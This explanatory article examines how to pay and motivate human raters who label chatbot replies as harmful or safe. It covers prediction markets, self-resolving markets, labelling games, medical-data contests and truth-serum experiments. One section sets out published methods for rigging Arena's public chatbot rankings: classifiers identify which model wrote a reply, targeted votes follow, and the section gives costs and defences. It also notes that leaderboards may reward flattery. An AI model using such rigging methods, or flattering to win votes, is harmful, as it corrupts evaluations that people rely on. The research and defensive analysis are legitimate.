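Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that three minutes of a rater's time is worth 50 cents. A rater who makes the same trade, from 0.5 to 0.8, on 1,000 replies works for about 50 hours and should earn $500 on average. The last column shows the standard deviation of those earnings.

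| Share examined | Value of a point | Gain on a correct trade, if examined | Loss on a wrong trade, if examined | Typical swing in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.26 | $1.22 | $2.38 | $45 |
| 10% | $2.59 | $12.19 | $23.77 | $151 |
| 1% | $25.94 | $122 | $238 | $481 |
| 0.1% | $259 | $1,219 | $2,377 | $1,523 |

The employer pays raters the same average amount in every row, so a smaller sample saves expert time but shifts the risk onto raters. Roughly one careful rater in a thousand would end the 50 hours owing money if experts examined 10% of the replies, compared with about one in eight if they examined 1%. For people who label hundreds of replies, a sample of around 10% therefore looks workable, but a 1% sample does not unless the employer spreads the risk over a team or a much longer period.

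Raters would also have to deposit money. At the 10% rate, someone with 100 open trades would have $2,377 at stake, far more than most raters could put up.

### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

An experiment on Foretold, an online forecasting platform, came close to this design. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of European industrialisation. One was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of its accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers picked eight claims at random for her to investigate, and the forecasters did not know which.

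Nineteen of the forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting. They earned a base fee plus a bonus for beating the group's combined forecast, much as a market maker pays raters for improving the price. The organisers later ran a modified version with workers from Positly, an online recruitment site. These workers earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three.

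The mailing-list group predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well. Its combined forecasts had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happened. The Positly workers scored about −4, similar to giving such an event a 5% chance, and Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates did about as badly.

The organisers found that asking the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, and that each dollar spent on them bought about 73% as much information. These figures imply that the group supplied nearly nine-tenths as much information as she did. Her time is limited, however, whereas forecasters can work on many claims at once. The Positly group had a negative return, because its average estimates were further from her conclusions than her own three-minute estimates were.

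Eight historical claims are a very small sample, and two smaller, earlier trials had produced poor forecasts. Van Nostrand also examined 80% of the claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when the chance of a check is low. She read the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions. The organisers had removed the probabilities, but the comments may still have biased her toward the forecasts. The Positly workers had less time and did not know whose judgment they were predicting, so the gap between the groups can't be attributed to skill alone.

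### What happens when raters can't lose money

One reader of the Foretold results objected that forecasters who cannot lose money can profit by making only extreme predictions, or by using fake accounts to lower the group's average. Both tricks work against Hanson's rule if the employer forgives losses. Someone with no idea whether a reply is harmful could push the price from 0.5 to 0.99, gain 6.83 points half the time and lose nothing the other half. With two accounts, the same person could lower the price to 0.01 with one and raise it to 0.99 with the other. If the verdict is "harmful", the second account gains 46 points and the employer forgives the first account's loss, so the employer's own loss is no longer limited to 6.93 points.

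The organisers answered that their scoring capped the possible winnings and that they had reason to trust these participants. They agreed that fake accounts would be a problem in an open system, and suggested paying newcomers only after they had a record of good forecasts.

An employer of regular raters can more easily fix this problem by paying an hourly wage, giving each rater a monthly bonus balance and deducting trading losses from that balance. Gains and losses offset each other over hundreds of trades, and raters don't have to put in their own money. A rater whose balance is nearly zero would still have a reason to gamble, so the starting balance must be large enough that careful raters rarely fall that low.

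### Markets that settle without a judge

Some questions have no judge whom everyone would trust, or would take one too long. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last trader's report in place of a verdict. Raters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and enter a probability. After each report the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the last report is *r*, a rater who moved the estimate from *q*<sub>old</sub> to *q*<sub>new</sub> receives, in units of *b*,

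*r* ln(*q*<sub>new</sub>/*q*<sub>old</sub>) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*<sub>new</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>old</sub>)).

This is Hanson's payment averaged over the two possible verdicts, using the last report as the probability of "harmful". The final *k* raters get a flat fee instead.

The flat fee is there because raters can influence whoever comes next. Suppose a rater who believes 80% enters 90%, and the next person trusts that report, leaves it at 90% and turns out to be last. At a liquidity of 10, the rater earns 3.68 points, compared with 1.93 for reporting honestly. When several more people with their own information report between the rater and the last person, they dilute the false report until it no longer earns more than an honest one. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that with a large enough *k*, each rater does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do. If each rater's private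 impression is either "harmful" or "safe" and is right between 60% and 95% of the time, their formula gives a *k* of six. The formula gives a larger *k* when raters' impressions are more finely graded, because the false reports closest to the truth are the hardest to make unprofitable.

At least seven people must look at a reply before the score affects anybody's pay, and an employer that wants fourteen scored reports on average must plan for twenty. The method might suit a few dozen disputed replies but would be far too expensive for a batch of thousands. For an employer with some trusted people, Srinivasan and colleagues mention the cheaper option of placing them at the end of the queue.

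If every rater repeats the opening estimate, nobody has improved it, so all the scored raters get zero. This removes the incentive to enter "safe" every time, but raters can still coordinate by judging length instead of harm. For example, the first rater can move the estimate for a long reply from 0.5 to 0.95, and earns 4.95 points when the last rater confirms it. The proof also assumes that raters share the same starting beliefs, reason perfectly about probabilities, don't mind risk, make independent mistakes and get their information without effort. Srinivasan and colleagues name accounting for that effort as an open problem.

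Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* describes a simpler market that accounts for the effort rating takes. Each rater answers yes or no, then buys or sells one unit of an asset that will be worth the share of "yes" answers. The employer sets the price at the share it expects. If the asset is worth up to $1, honest raters in the earlier batch with 10% harmful replies gain an average of 32 cents on a reply they find harmful and 7 cents on one they find safe, the same as under correlated agreement. However, the employer must know the expected share beforehand, and the method does not address shared blind spots.

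### Paying for the reasons

A price of 0.8 doesn't tell a safety team that the problem is warfarin. Hossain and colleagues change Hanson's rule so that raters also earn money for evidence, such as a link to a drug-interaction warning. The liquidity falls as the quality of the collected evidence rises. A rater who leaves the probability *q* alone but submits something that lowers the liquidity from 10 to 9 earns, on average,

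(10 − 9) × [−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)],

which is 0.69 points at a price of 0.5 and 0.10 points at 0.02. Evidence therefore earns most when the group is least certain. A rater who does this can't lose, whatever the verdict, so the rule gives people who dislike betting a way to contribute.

When no outside verdict is available, the evidence settles the market. The main example in *Evidence Markets* is which of several AI models is better at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question that only some of the models answer correctly. After a set number of pieces, the program draws the winner in a lottery that favors answers with more supporting evidence. The lottery has to be quite random, or traders could gain by holding back evidence against their own bets. Suppose the market closes after 100 pieces, one trader holds five of them, and the employer wants to be sure that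 withholding them changes the chances of the two outcomes by no more than 0.05 in total. By the paper's formula, the lottery must then be so random that 100 pieces all pointing to "harmful" would produce that result only 73% of the time. The employer can still read the evidence and ignore the lottery when it chooses the label.

The market also needs a way to reject evidence that is false, irrelevant or repeated. Other traders would approve whatever helps their own positions, so Hossain and colleagues give the job to an AI model. A trader who disagrees with the model's decision can stake money on a challenge, and loses the stake if the decision doesn't change after the model reviews the objection. An employer that wants the labels in order to test a similar AI model would be relying on the same kind of model it is trying to check.

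### How people and AI models have traded

The results for these last three designs are theorems. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing with people the most important next step, and *Evidence Markets* contains no experiments.

People have traded in simpler markets without a judge, though. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) argued that when a market settles on something internal, such as its own prices, the wording of the question is the only thing that all traders can expect each other to notice, so they should bet as if the question would get a real answer. In a laboratory experiment, trading was very similar to trading in an ordinary market. A later comparison by Ahlstrom-Vij, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that the two kinds of market were practically equal in average accuracy.

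Lehmann is not persuaded, because shares in such a market are worth only what other traders will pay for them, as in a financial bubble. Lehmann also dismisses a result that might seem to support these markets. Traders in one market predicted whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and were right 75% of the time. The organisers eventually settled the market on its final prices because the repeat studies took too long, but the traders had expected real results when they bet.

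Lehmann's worry seems more relevant to paid labelling. People in a short experiment may simply answer the question they are asked, but raters who trade on thousands of replies have time to notice that "safe" nearly always wins, much as players in the Halloween game drifted toward a common answer.

Researchers have also run market-style tests in which all the traders are AI models. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. When the models also staked fictional coins, 81.5% of their predictions were right, compared with 79.1% without stakes, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 170 largest bets, 168 were correct, compared with only 74% of the smallest. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, had one copy of a model state a probability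 while another copy argued for changing it. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for one family of models. For two other families, it rose much less or not at all on most tests. Both copies were assumed to act in good faith. Because Todasco's coins were fictional, that test does not show whether paying a tired person $2.59 a point would lead them to look up a drug.

### Thousands of markets with hardly any traders

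A market on one chatbot reply might attract only three traders, far fewer than an election market. An automated market maker helps when there are so few. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets run by Hanson's rule were more accurate than markets where people traded only with each other. The advantage was especially clear on questions with few traders. In the Foretold experiment, too, most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim.

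In a thin market, however, later raters earn much less than the first. Suppose half of the replies are harmful and every rater is independently right 90% of the time. At a liquidity of 10, the first rater to trade on a reply expects to earn 3.68 points, the second 1.46 and the third 0.83, though each spends the same three minutes reading. If raters can choose which replies to rate, they will race to be first, which encourages skimming. The employer could assign replies in a random order, so that everyone gets a fair share of early turns, or raise the liquidity for later turns, which would cost more.

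Trading is also harder to learn than clicking "harmful". Researchers who compared market experiments on Mechanical Turk and in the laboratory found that prices on Mechanical Turk reflected the traders' information less often. They suggested that workers there cannot handle as much complexity under time pressure.

Asking raters for probabilities may work as well as running a market. In *Are markets more accurate than polls*, people traded on geopolitical events and stated their own probability before each trade. When combined by previously tested methods, those probabilities were at least as accurate as the market prices. Combining the probabilities with the prices was better than using prices alone. Geopolitical forecasting is very different from safety labelling, but an employer could ask each rater for a probability, score it against the judge's sample and average the answers.

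### Following the price

A rater who sees a price of 0.9 on a reply can leave it unchanged. They neither earn nor lose anything, and the employer can't tell whether they read the reply and agreed or didn't read it. The Foretold organisers suspected that the visible group forecast had influenced later participants.

Hanson's rule rewards justified disagreement well. In the example with 90% accurate raters, someone who finds the reply safe after one person has pushed the price to 0.9 should move it back to 0.5, for an expected gain of 5.11 points, more than the first rater expected to make. But raters can earn this only if they read the reply, and reading will usually just confirm the price. They may also defer to the price because they doubt their own judgment. Asking raters for a private probability before showing them the price would reduce both problems and give the employer a second set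 of labels to average.

### Raters who want a particular label

Some raters may care more about the label than about their trading profit, for example because their firm's contract depends on a model passing the test. If such a rater pushes the price of a reply from an honest 0.9 down to 0.2 and the judge examines the reply, the rater can expect to lose 11.5 points. An honest rater who moves the price back can expect to gain the same amount. In a busy market, this expected profit attracts raters who correct the price.

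In a thin market, nobody may return to correct a manipulated price before the close. The manipulator's expected loss also falls to 1.15 points if the judge examines only a tenth of the replies and the employer hasn't raised the stakes. Closing each market at a random moment makes last-minute manipulation harder to time. The employer can also add to the judge's random sample any reply whose price moved sharply near the close.

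Manipulation is a greater danger without a judge, because a manipulator whose report settles the market also decides who gets paid. Stopping the market at random limits this danger. If three of the thirty people who might trade on a reply want it labelled "safe", the chance that one of them reports last is about 10%. If the employer instead settled on the closing price at an announced time, those three could wait until the end and choose the result.

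### Predicting the judge's mistakes

Raters in a judge-settled market earn money by predicting the judge's verdict, whether or not it is right. Random mistakes by the judge do little damage. If the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, a rater who is certain that a reply is harmful should stop raising the price at 0.9, and the employer can correct for this by subtracting 0.1 from the price and dividing the result by 0.8.

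A judge's predictable mistakes are worse than unpredictable ones because traders can profit by anticipating them. Suppose the judge is a busy doctor who passes most polite replies and would catch the problem with ibuprofen only 30% of the time. A pharmacist who knows that the reply is dangerous earns most by trading the price to 0.3, so the label repeats the doctor's mistake. The judge therefore needs more time and better sources than the raters have, which is practical when the sample is small, and should not see the prices before judging. Van Nostrand researched two of her claims for another three hours each and reconsidered the rest a week later. Her answers hardly changed, which showed that she was consistent, but she could have repeated the same mistakes.

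The Foretold organisers suggested asking forecasters for two numbers, their prediction of the judge's conclusion and their own belief. Someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees may know something the judge doesn't. The pharmacist would enter 30% for the doctor's verdict and perhaps 95% for the real chance of harm. The employer could then send the reply for a second opinion. Forecasters wouldn't be paid for the second number, so the employer could use it to flag a reply for review but shouldn't use it to replace the label.

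## What do points, leaderboards and contests add?

A game can attract people who would never label chatbot replies for the money. It can also keep them attentive through many dull items, teach them by showing the right answer after each one, rank them against each other and give the best a prize. Designers usually combine several of these features, which makes it hard to tell which ones improve the labels. Showing players the right answer should make them more accurate, but a prize for first place can reward dishonest reports.

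### Two strangers and a picture

The best-known labelling game is the ESP game, named after extrasensory perception, which Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University put online in 2003. Computers could not yet tell what most photographs showed, so von Ahn had people do it for fun:

1. The site pairs a player with a random stranger. The two cannot communicate.
2. Both see the same picture, and each types words that might describe it.
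3. Once both have typed the same word, it becomes a label for the picture, and the next picture appears. A pair has two and a half minutes to label 15 pictures, and can skip one if both want to.
4. When the picture comes up again in a later game, the agreed word is on a list of banned words, so the new pair has to find another.

A pair of players produced about 3.9 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could have labelled all 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. The game had actually collected 36 million labels by May 2008, which would have taken around 300,000 hours of unpaid play. The site mixed in gold questions to catch cheats and kept a label only after several pairs had agreed on it.

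The picture game behind output agreement rewards obvious words over precise ones, for the reason given earlier. The game bans some words to rule out the most obvious label, but players then move to the next most obvious one. The banned words also give hints. If "sky" and "cloud" are banned, "blue" is a good guess for someone who hasn't looked at the picture. Researchers at Microsoft built a program that played by predicting the next label from the existing ones, without seeing the image. Labels that a program can guess this way add little information.

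Keeping players is also hard. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, say they know of no game that has sustained data collection for machine learning. Projects in other sciences have lasted longer, such as Foldit, a game where players fold proteins, and Zooniverse, where volunteers classify galaxies.

### Medical students practising for prizes

DiagnosUs, a phone app from Centaur Labs, gives many of its players a practical reason to stay. According to MIT News' *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI*, co-founder Erik Duhaime got the idea from watching his wife, then a medical student, spend hours on flash-card apps. About half of the app's tens of thousands of users are medical students. Users compete to label skin photographs, heart sounds and other medical data, and accurate players win small cash prizes, which Duhaime says amount to "coffee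 money" for most people.

In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues describe a contest in which players watched short ultrasound clips of lungs and looked for B-lines, bright streaks that indicate congestion. Players labelled each clip as having no B-lines, separate ("discrete") B-lines or merged ("confluent") ones. Six specialists had already labelled 393 of the 2,384 clips. The researchers used 195 of these to train and score players and kept the other 198 as a test set.

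After each answer, a player saw either the correct label or a message of thanks. The clips came in random order, so players couldn't tell beforehand which ones would count toward a prize. A player's score was the share of correct answers on their last 50 scored clips. The app ignored answers from players whose score was below 80% at that moment, and from newcomers who hadn't yet answered 25 scored clips. Once one label led by three votes, or the clip had 15 usable answers, the app adopted the most popular label and began using the clip as a scored one.

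The contest ran for 138 hours, and 426 people gave 99,238 answers. Only 114 ever scored well enough for their answers to count, and the app discarded about two-thirds of all answers. Prizes totaled $1,100, with a maximum of $25 per person. If players worked at the specialists' pace of 3.9 clips a minute, they earned an average of about $2.60 an hour, so most of them probably took part for practice or fun.

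On the test clips, the crowd's labels and the specialists' matched the reference answers this often:

| Reference answer | Clips | Crowd | Average specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |

The overall difference could be due to chance. But the comparison slightly favoured the specialists, because each one's opinion had helped to set the reference answer. When the researchers compared each specialist with the other five, the crowd scored 87.4% and the specialists 80.8%. Seven answers per clip from qualified players were enough to come close to the crowd's best accuracy.

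The results for each type of clip are less reassuring for safety work. The crowd's lead came from the clips without B-lines, and it mislabelled half of those with discrete B-lines. If all three types counted equally, the specialists would lead by 78.2% to 76.1%. Harmful chatbot replies can also be rare and subtle, so a crowd might match experts overall and still approve many replies like the one about warfarin.

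Scoring later players against the crowd's labels adds another risk. If most players miss a faint B-line, the app will tell the next player who spots it that they are wrong and lower their score.

In *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023) used the app to classify skin lesions. They collected 144,383 answers in two weeks and took the most popular label for each image, which was correct 78.1% of the time. In an earlier study, dermatologists with at least ten years' experience averaged 74.7% on images from the same collection. Both DiagnosUs studies compared the combined answers of many players with those of one doctor at a time, so a panel of dermatologists might well have beaten the crowd.

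### Five changes at once

Neither study shows that the game itself made the labels better. DiagnosUs combines competition, prizes, training, filtering by past performance and aggregation, and the ultrasound contest had no comparison group without any of them. Aggregation clearly helped, since individual players levelled off at about 80% while their combined labels reached 87.9%. Training may also have helped, because players' average accuracy rose over the first 75 or so test clips. But the average included only those still playing, so some of the rise could have come from weaker players giving up.

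Centaur Labs could separate these effects by randomly assigning some players to compete without a leaderboard, others without prizes and others without feedback. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. Three members of the ultrasound team own shares in the company: Duhaime, its chief executive; Jin, an employee; and a former employee.

The company's success stories need similar caution. MIT News describes a 2021 contest on recordings of brain activity in which two medical students in Ghana beat everyone at a conference of about 50 epilepsy specialists. The students may have been very good, but winners of contests with many entrants also tend to be lucky.

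In 2019 Feyisetan and Simperl reported experiments that came closer to testing contests themselves. Paid workers marked names in Twitter posts on a labelling site called Wordsmith, which added points, badges and a leaderboard to ordinary pay. In live contests, a worker's reward depended on their rank. Other workers did the same task on CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online jobs, with no contest or time limit. Rewarding only the best contributors could produce labels faster, but it might lower quality on some kinds of annotation. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leaderboard, because the contests also added time pressure and ran on a different website.

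### Why a prize for first place rewards dishonest reports

Competition causes a more basic problem when raters report probabilities, because it can give them a reason to misreport. Under a proper scoring rule, raters get the highest average score by reporting honestly. But a rater who wants first prize has to outscore everyone else, so they may gamble on a dishonest report even though it lowers their average.

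Suppose two raters compete for one prize on a single reply, under the quadratic rule. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that the reply is harmful and expects the second to enter 90%. If the first rater honestly enters 80%, they win only if the reply is safe, which they think is 20% likely. If they enter 95% instead, they win whenever the reply is harmful, which they think is 80% likely. The numbers come from an example in the extended 2021 version of *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018).

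Larger contests have the same problem. In an invented example, 101 raters judge five gold questions, and all of them think each reply has a 70% chance of being harmful. If everyone enters 70%, they all tie, and each has about a 1% chance of winning a random draw for the prize. The table shows how one rater would do by entering a different percentage for all five replies while the others stay at 70%.

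| Entry on every reply | Wins if | Chance of the prize | Expected score per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Three or fewer replies are harmful | 47% | 0.78 |
| 70% | The draw for the tie goes their way | 1% | 0.79 |
| 80% | Four or five replies are harmful | 53% | 0.78 |
| 100% | All five replies are harmful | 17% | 0.70 |

The rater gains a great deal by standing out, and doing so barely lowers their average score. Once the others realise this, they will change their entries too, and everybody will spend time guessing what their rivals will do.

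Forecasters do this in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Landgraf modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The best rater can also lose a contest that has a single prize. Suppose a reply has a 50% chance of a "harmful" verdict, and three raters enter 40%, 50% and 60%. The rater who entered 60% wins if the verdict is "harmful", and the one who entered 40% wins if it is "safe", so the rater who correctly entered 50% cannot win.

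Contests on yes-or-no labels are less vulnerable to strategic answers, because players can't exaggerate a label like "harmful". But a player who is behind near the end may still gamble on unusual answers.

Leaderboards can also distort which items people choose. Sempere points out in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters can improve their average by picking easy questions. On sites that reward making many forecasts, newcomers can climb the rankings by copying the group's median. An employer can prevent raters from picking easy items by assigning the items, and prevent copying by hiding other raters' answers until everyone has finished.

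### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues' remedy is to hold a lottery in which better scores give raters better odds. With *n* raters, the chance that a given rater wins is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (their score − the average score of the others),

where scores run from 0 to 1 under a proper scoring rule. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and whatever one rater gains the others lose, so the chances always add up to 1. Raters cannot change the others' scores, so each does best by maximising their own expected score, which means reporting honestly.

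In the two-rater example, the first rater now has a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly entering 80% and a 49.4% chance by entering 95%. Witkowski and colleagues proved that a rule can always make honesty strictly best only if it picks the winner partly by chance. A rater can enter any of infinitely many probabilities, but without chance there are only finitely many possible outcomes, so some false reports must give the same result as an honest one.

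However, the lottery barely rewards skill. In a contest with *n* raters, no rater's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect rater among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For longer contests, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each item and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Raters still do best by reporting honestly if they believe the items are unrelated, and with enough items the most accurate rater is almost certain to win.

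The number of items needed for a careful rater to be likely to win depends on how many people compete. Suppose one rater reads carefully and averages 0.91 under the quadratic rule, while another enters 50% every time and gets 0.75. The careful rater wins each item's lottery 58% of the time, and wins a contest of 100 items about 95% of the time. But against 99 people who all enter 50%, the careful rater would need more than 20,000 items to have a better than even chance of winning, and employers are unlikely to have that many reference answers.

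Sempere describes the same trade-off. People have little reason to work hard if the odds are too even, but the original problem returns if the odds favour the top few too strongly. Raters might also misunderstand the lottery. Like the binarized rule, it pays in chances to win, and many students who saw the exact chances under that rule hedged toward 50%. An employer with a hundred raters would do better to pay each rater by their own average score, and to announce any winner only after a very long run of items.

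### Chatbot rankings that anyone can vote on

The chatbots are the competitors on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It scores each model so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. Visitors are not paid to vote and have no reference answer to match.

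Other people have a lot of money at stake in the result. Companies use the rankings to market their models. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) reported about $20 million of trading in one month on markets about AI, and described a trader who watches the site's rankings. Struct lists a market on whether Meta would have the top model by the end of 2025. It had $182,000 in trades, and the site's scores determined the outcome.

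The site hides the models' names to make it harder to vote for a favourite, but models have recognisable writing styles. Researchers from Google and four universities showed how to exploit this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They collected 50 replies to each prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple program to recognise a model by the words it used. With the best prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models. An attacker could use it to find a chosen model's replies and vote for them.

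The researchers tested the attack on a copy of the ranking built from 1.7 million past votes. It took 3,127 dishonest votes to raise the fifth-placed model to first. Because that model appeared in few comparisons, the attacker had to ask roughly 206,000 questions to cast those votes. Moving the 129th-placed model up four places took only 381 votes. Without defences, nearly all of the attack's cost would be the $440 needed to build the recognition program.

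*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the comparisons that the first attack does not use. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. For example, a vote against the model one place above the target helps the target, regardless of that model's opponent. The attack program identifies both models in each comparison and casts whichever vote helps the target most. In simulations, a few hundred such votes could improve a model's rank, and one small model rose 15 places in a longer run.

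Close rankings are fragile even when nobody cheats. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing just 2 of 57,477 votes. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. First place, which people bet on, can therefore depend on a couple of odd votes. The new leader was another version of GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that two votes could put a poor model on top. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was much sturdier, and the researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgments to change the leader.

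### Making dishonest votes expensive

By January 2025, Arena was blocking bots, limiting how often people could vote, checking for suspicious voting patterns and discarding votes when a reply revealed the model's name. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. It said then that it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking.

These defences are meant to make an attack cost more than it is worth. The researchers who worked on them with Arena don't expect them to stop a wealthy attacker, who could hire many real people to vote. Logins and voting limits force an attacker to obtain many accounts. Refusing to count votes on a repeated prompt would force the attacker to train a new recognition program each time, at about $2.20 per prompt. Moving the fifth-placed model to first would then cost about $7,000 if only votes used up prompts, or about $450,000 if every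 question did. Even $7,000 is far more than $440, but it might not deter someone with a large bet.

Looking for odd voting patterns works against careless attackers. Someone who always votes for one model and votes at random in other comparisons soon stands out from ordinary visitors. A smarter attacker can look normal by following the public ranking in those other comparisons. The site could respond by publishing slightly altered scores and detecting anyone who follows them too closely, but larger alterations make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

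Developers can cheat more easily than outsiders. They can recognise their own model's replies without a separate program, either by keeping a record of everything it writes or by hiding a statistical watermark in the text.

Companies can also improve their rank without false votes. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta privately tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that the site let companies publish only their best result. The study found that entering ten nearly identical versions could add about 100 points to a model's score. Arena replied that the real gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. By a rough calculation, picking the best of ten equally good versions after 3,000 votes each would add about 10 points through luck alone, so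 a gain of 100 points would need far fewer votes or real differences between the versions. Arena's reply seems right about luck, but a company that tests many versions can also learn what voters like, which may include flattery.

### Do rewards drive out interest?

Arena's visitors and the ESP game's players took part without pay. Santy and colleagues argue that AI developers should rely more on people's own interest in a task, because paying them can make their work worse. They suggest that people who are paid for something they enjoy begin to see it as a job or feel controlled. As their interest fades, the employer raises pay and tightens supervision, and workers focus on finishing quickly. Dividing the work into tiny, repetitive tasks weakens their interest further, because they no longer see what the work is for.

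Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who already liked to draw. The researchers promised some children a reward for drawing, surprised others with one afterwards and gave the rest nothing. Once the rewards stopped, the children who were promised one spent much less of their free time drawing than the other two groups. The drawings they made for the reward were also rated slightly lower.

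This result may not apply to most paid raters. The children had enjoyed drawing before anyone offered them a reward, and the clearest effect appeared after the rewards stopped. Few people would read hundreds of chatbot replies about drug interactions for fun, and an employer that wants them to continue will keep paying. Santy and colleagues also point to the quality of Wikipedia, but its volunteers choose subjects they care about, while raters usually have to rate whatever they are assigned.

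However, Santy and colleagues also cite several studies that support the common view that higher pay leads to more effort and better work. In the image-marking experiments described earlier, adding warnings and bonuses to visible gold questions improved quality. Money can also lead people to become interested in the work. Andrews Gyabaah, one of the two students in Ghana, told Centaur Labs that money was the reason for starting, but that the app turned out to help a lot in the clinic.

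The danger is probably greatest for volunteers. If Arena began paying for votes, it might lose some of the curious visitors who make its questions varied, and would attract people who click as fast as they can. Santy and colleagues suggest recognising volunteers afterwards instead of promising them payment. That could suit a site people visit for fun, but not someone who rates replies for a living and needs to know beforehand what the work pays.

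## Do incentives or rater skill matter more for accuracy?

An employer can spend extra money on bonuses for careful work or on hiring better raters, but few experiments measure both effects on the same task. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) measured both and found that the gap in accuracy between workers in different countries was larger than the effect of any incentive tested.

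### Fourteen ways to motivate a worker

Shaw and colleagues asked people in an online labour market to look at a website and answer five questions about it. They tried 14 schemes, some social and some financial, and 2,055 people finished the task. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Instructions based on the Bayesian truth serum added 0.47, and a penalty for disagreeing with the majority added 0.46. A reward for accuracy added only 0.14.

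Only the first two gains remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, an experiment with 14 useless schemes has about an even chance of producing at least one apparent success at the usual 5% threshold.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports performance bonuses of only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. The researchers paid everyone the maximum bonus instead of applying the truth-serum formula. The experiment therefore tested what people do after reading about a payment rule, and it can't show how they would behave after seeing the rule pay out.

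That limits what an employer can conclude from the penalty for disagreement. Paying for agreement fails when raters learn that they can match each other without reading, and these workers did only one short task, so they had no chance to learn this. The two successful schemes both made workers think about how other people would answer. This may have helped only by slowing them down, as the unpaid confidence slider seems to have done for people listening for jackhammers.

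The gap between workers in the United States and workers in India was 0.74 correct answers, more than one and a half times the best incentive's effect. Shaw and colleagues assigned the incentive schemes at random but could not do the same with country, so the gap may reflect familiarity with English or with American websites as much as general ability. That familiarity is still a skill for labelling, but country is a crude way to select for it. An employer that hired by country would turn away many good raters whom a ten-minute test would have found.

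### The truth serum with real payments

A later experiment by Schoenegger and Verheyen did apply the truth-serum formula. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* repeated a 2021 study in which the method had changed people's answers to four of seven opinion questions. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 706 people in Britain. One group earned a flat £1.15. Another read that an algorithm developed at MIT would score how truthful their answers were and that the top third would earn an extra £1.

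The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions, though the difference on one came extremely close to significance. The average difference was also smaller than in the 2021 study. Schoenegger and Verheyen count this as a failed replication, but their study had too few participants to detect small effects, and they don't rule out that the method helps with other kinds of question.

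Two further groups helped to separate the effects of the method's parts. One predicted other people's answers without any bonus, and the other had the same chance of a bonus but no truth-serum instructions. The results showed no clear pattern. The prediction group differed from the flat-pay group on one question, which is weak evidence that predicting other people's answers can change one's own.

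This experiment measured whether the spread of answers changed on questions such as whether torture is ever morally permissible. Nobody can mark those answers right or wrong, so the experiment did not directly measure accuracy. If people in the flat-pay group were already answering honestly, even a perfect incentive for honesty would have changed nothing. Shaw's workers had to find facts on a website, where a little more care could raise their scores. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives an employer much reason to think the formula itself improves labels.

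### More pay, or pay for better work

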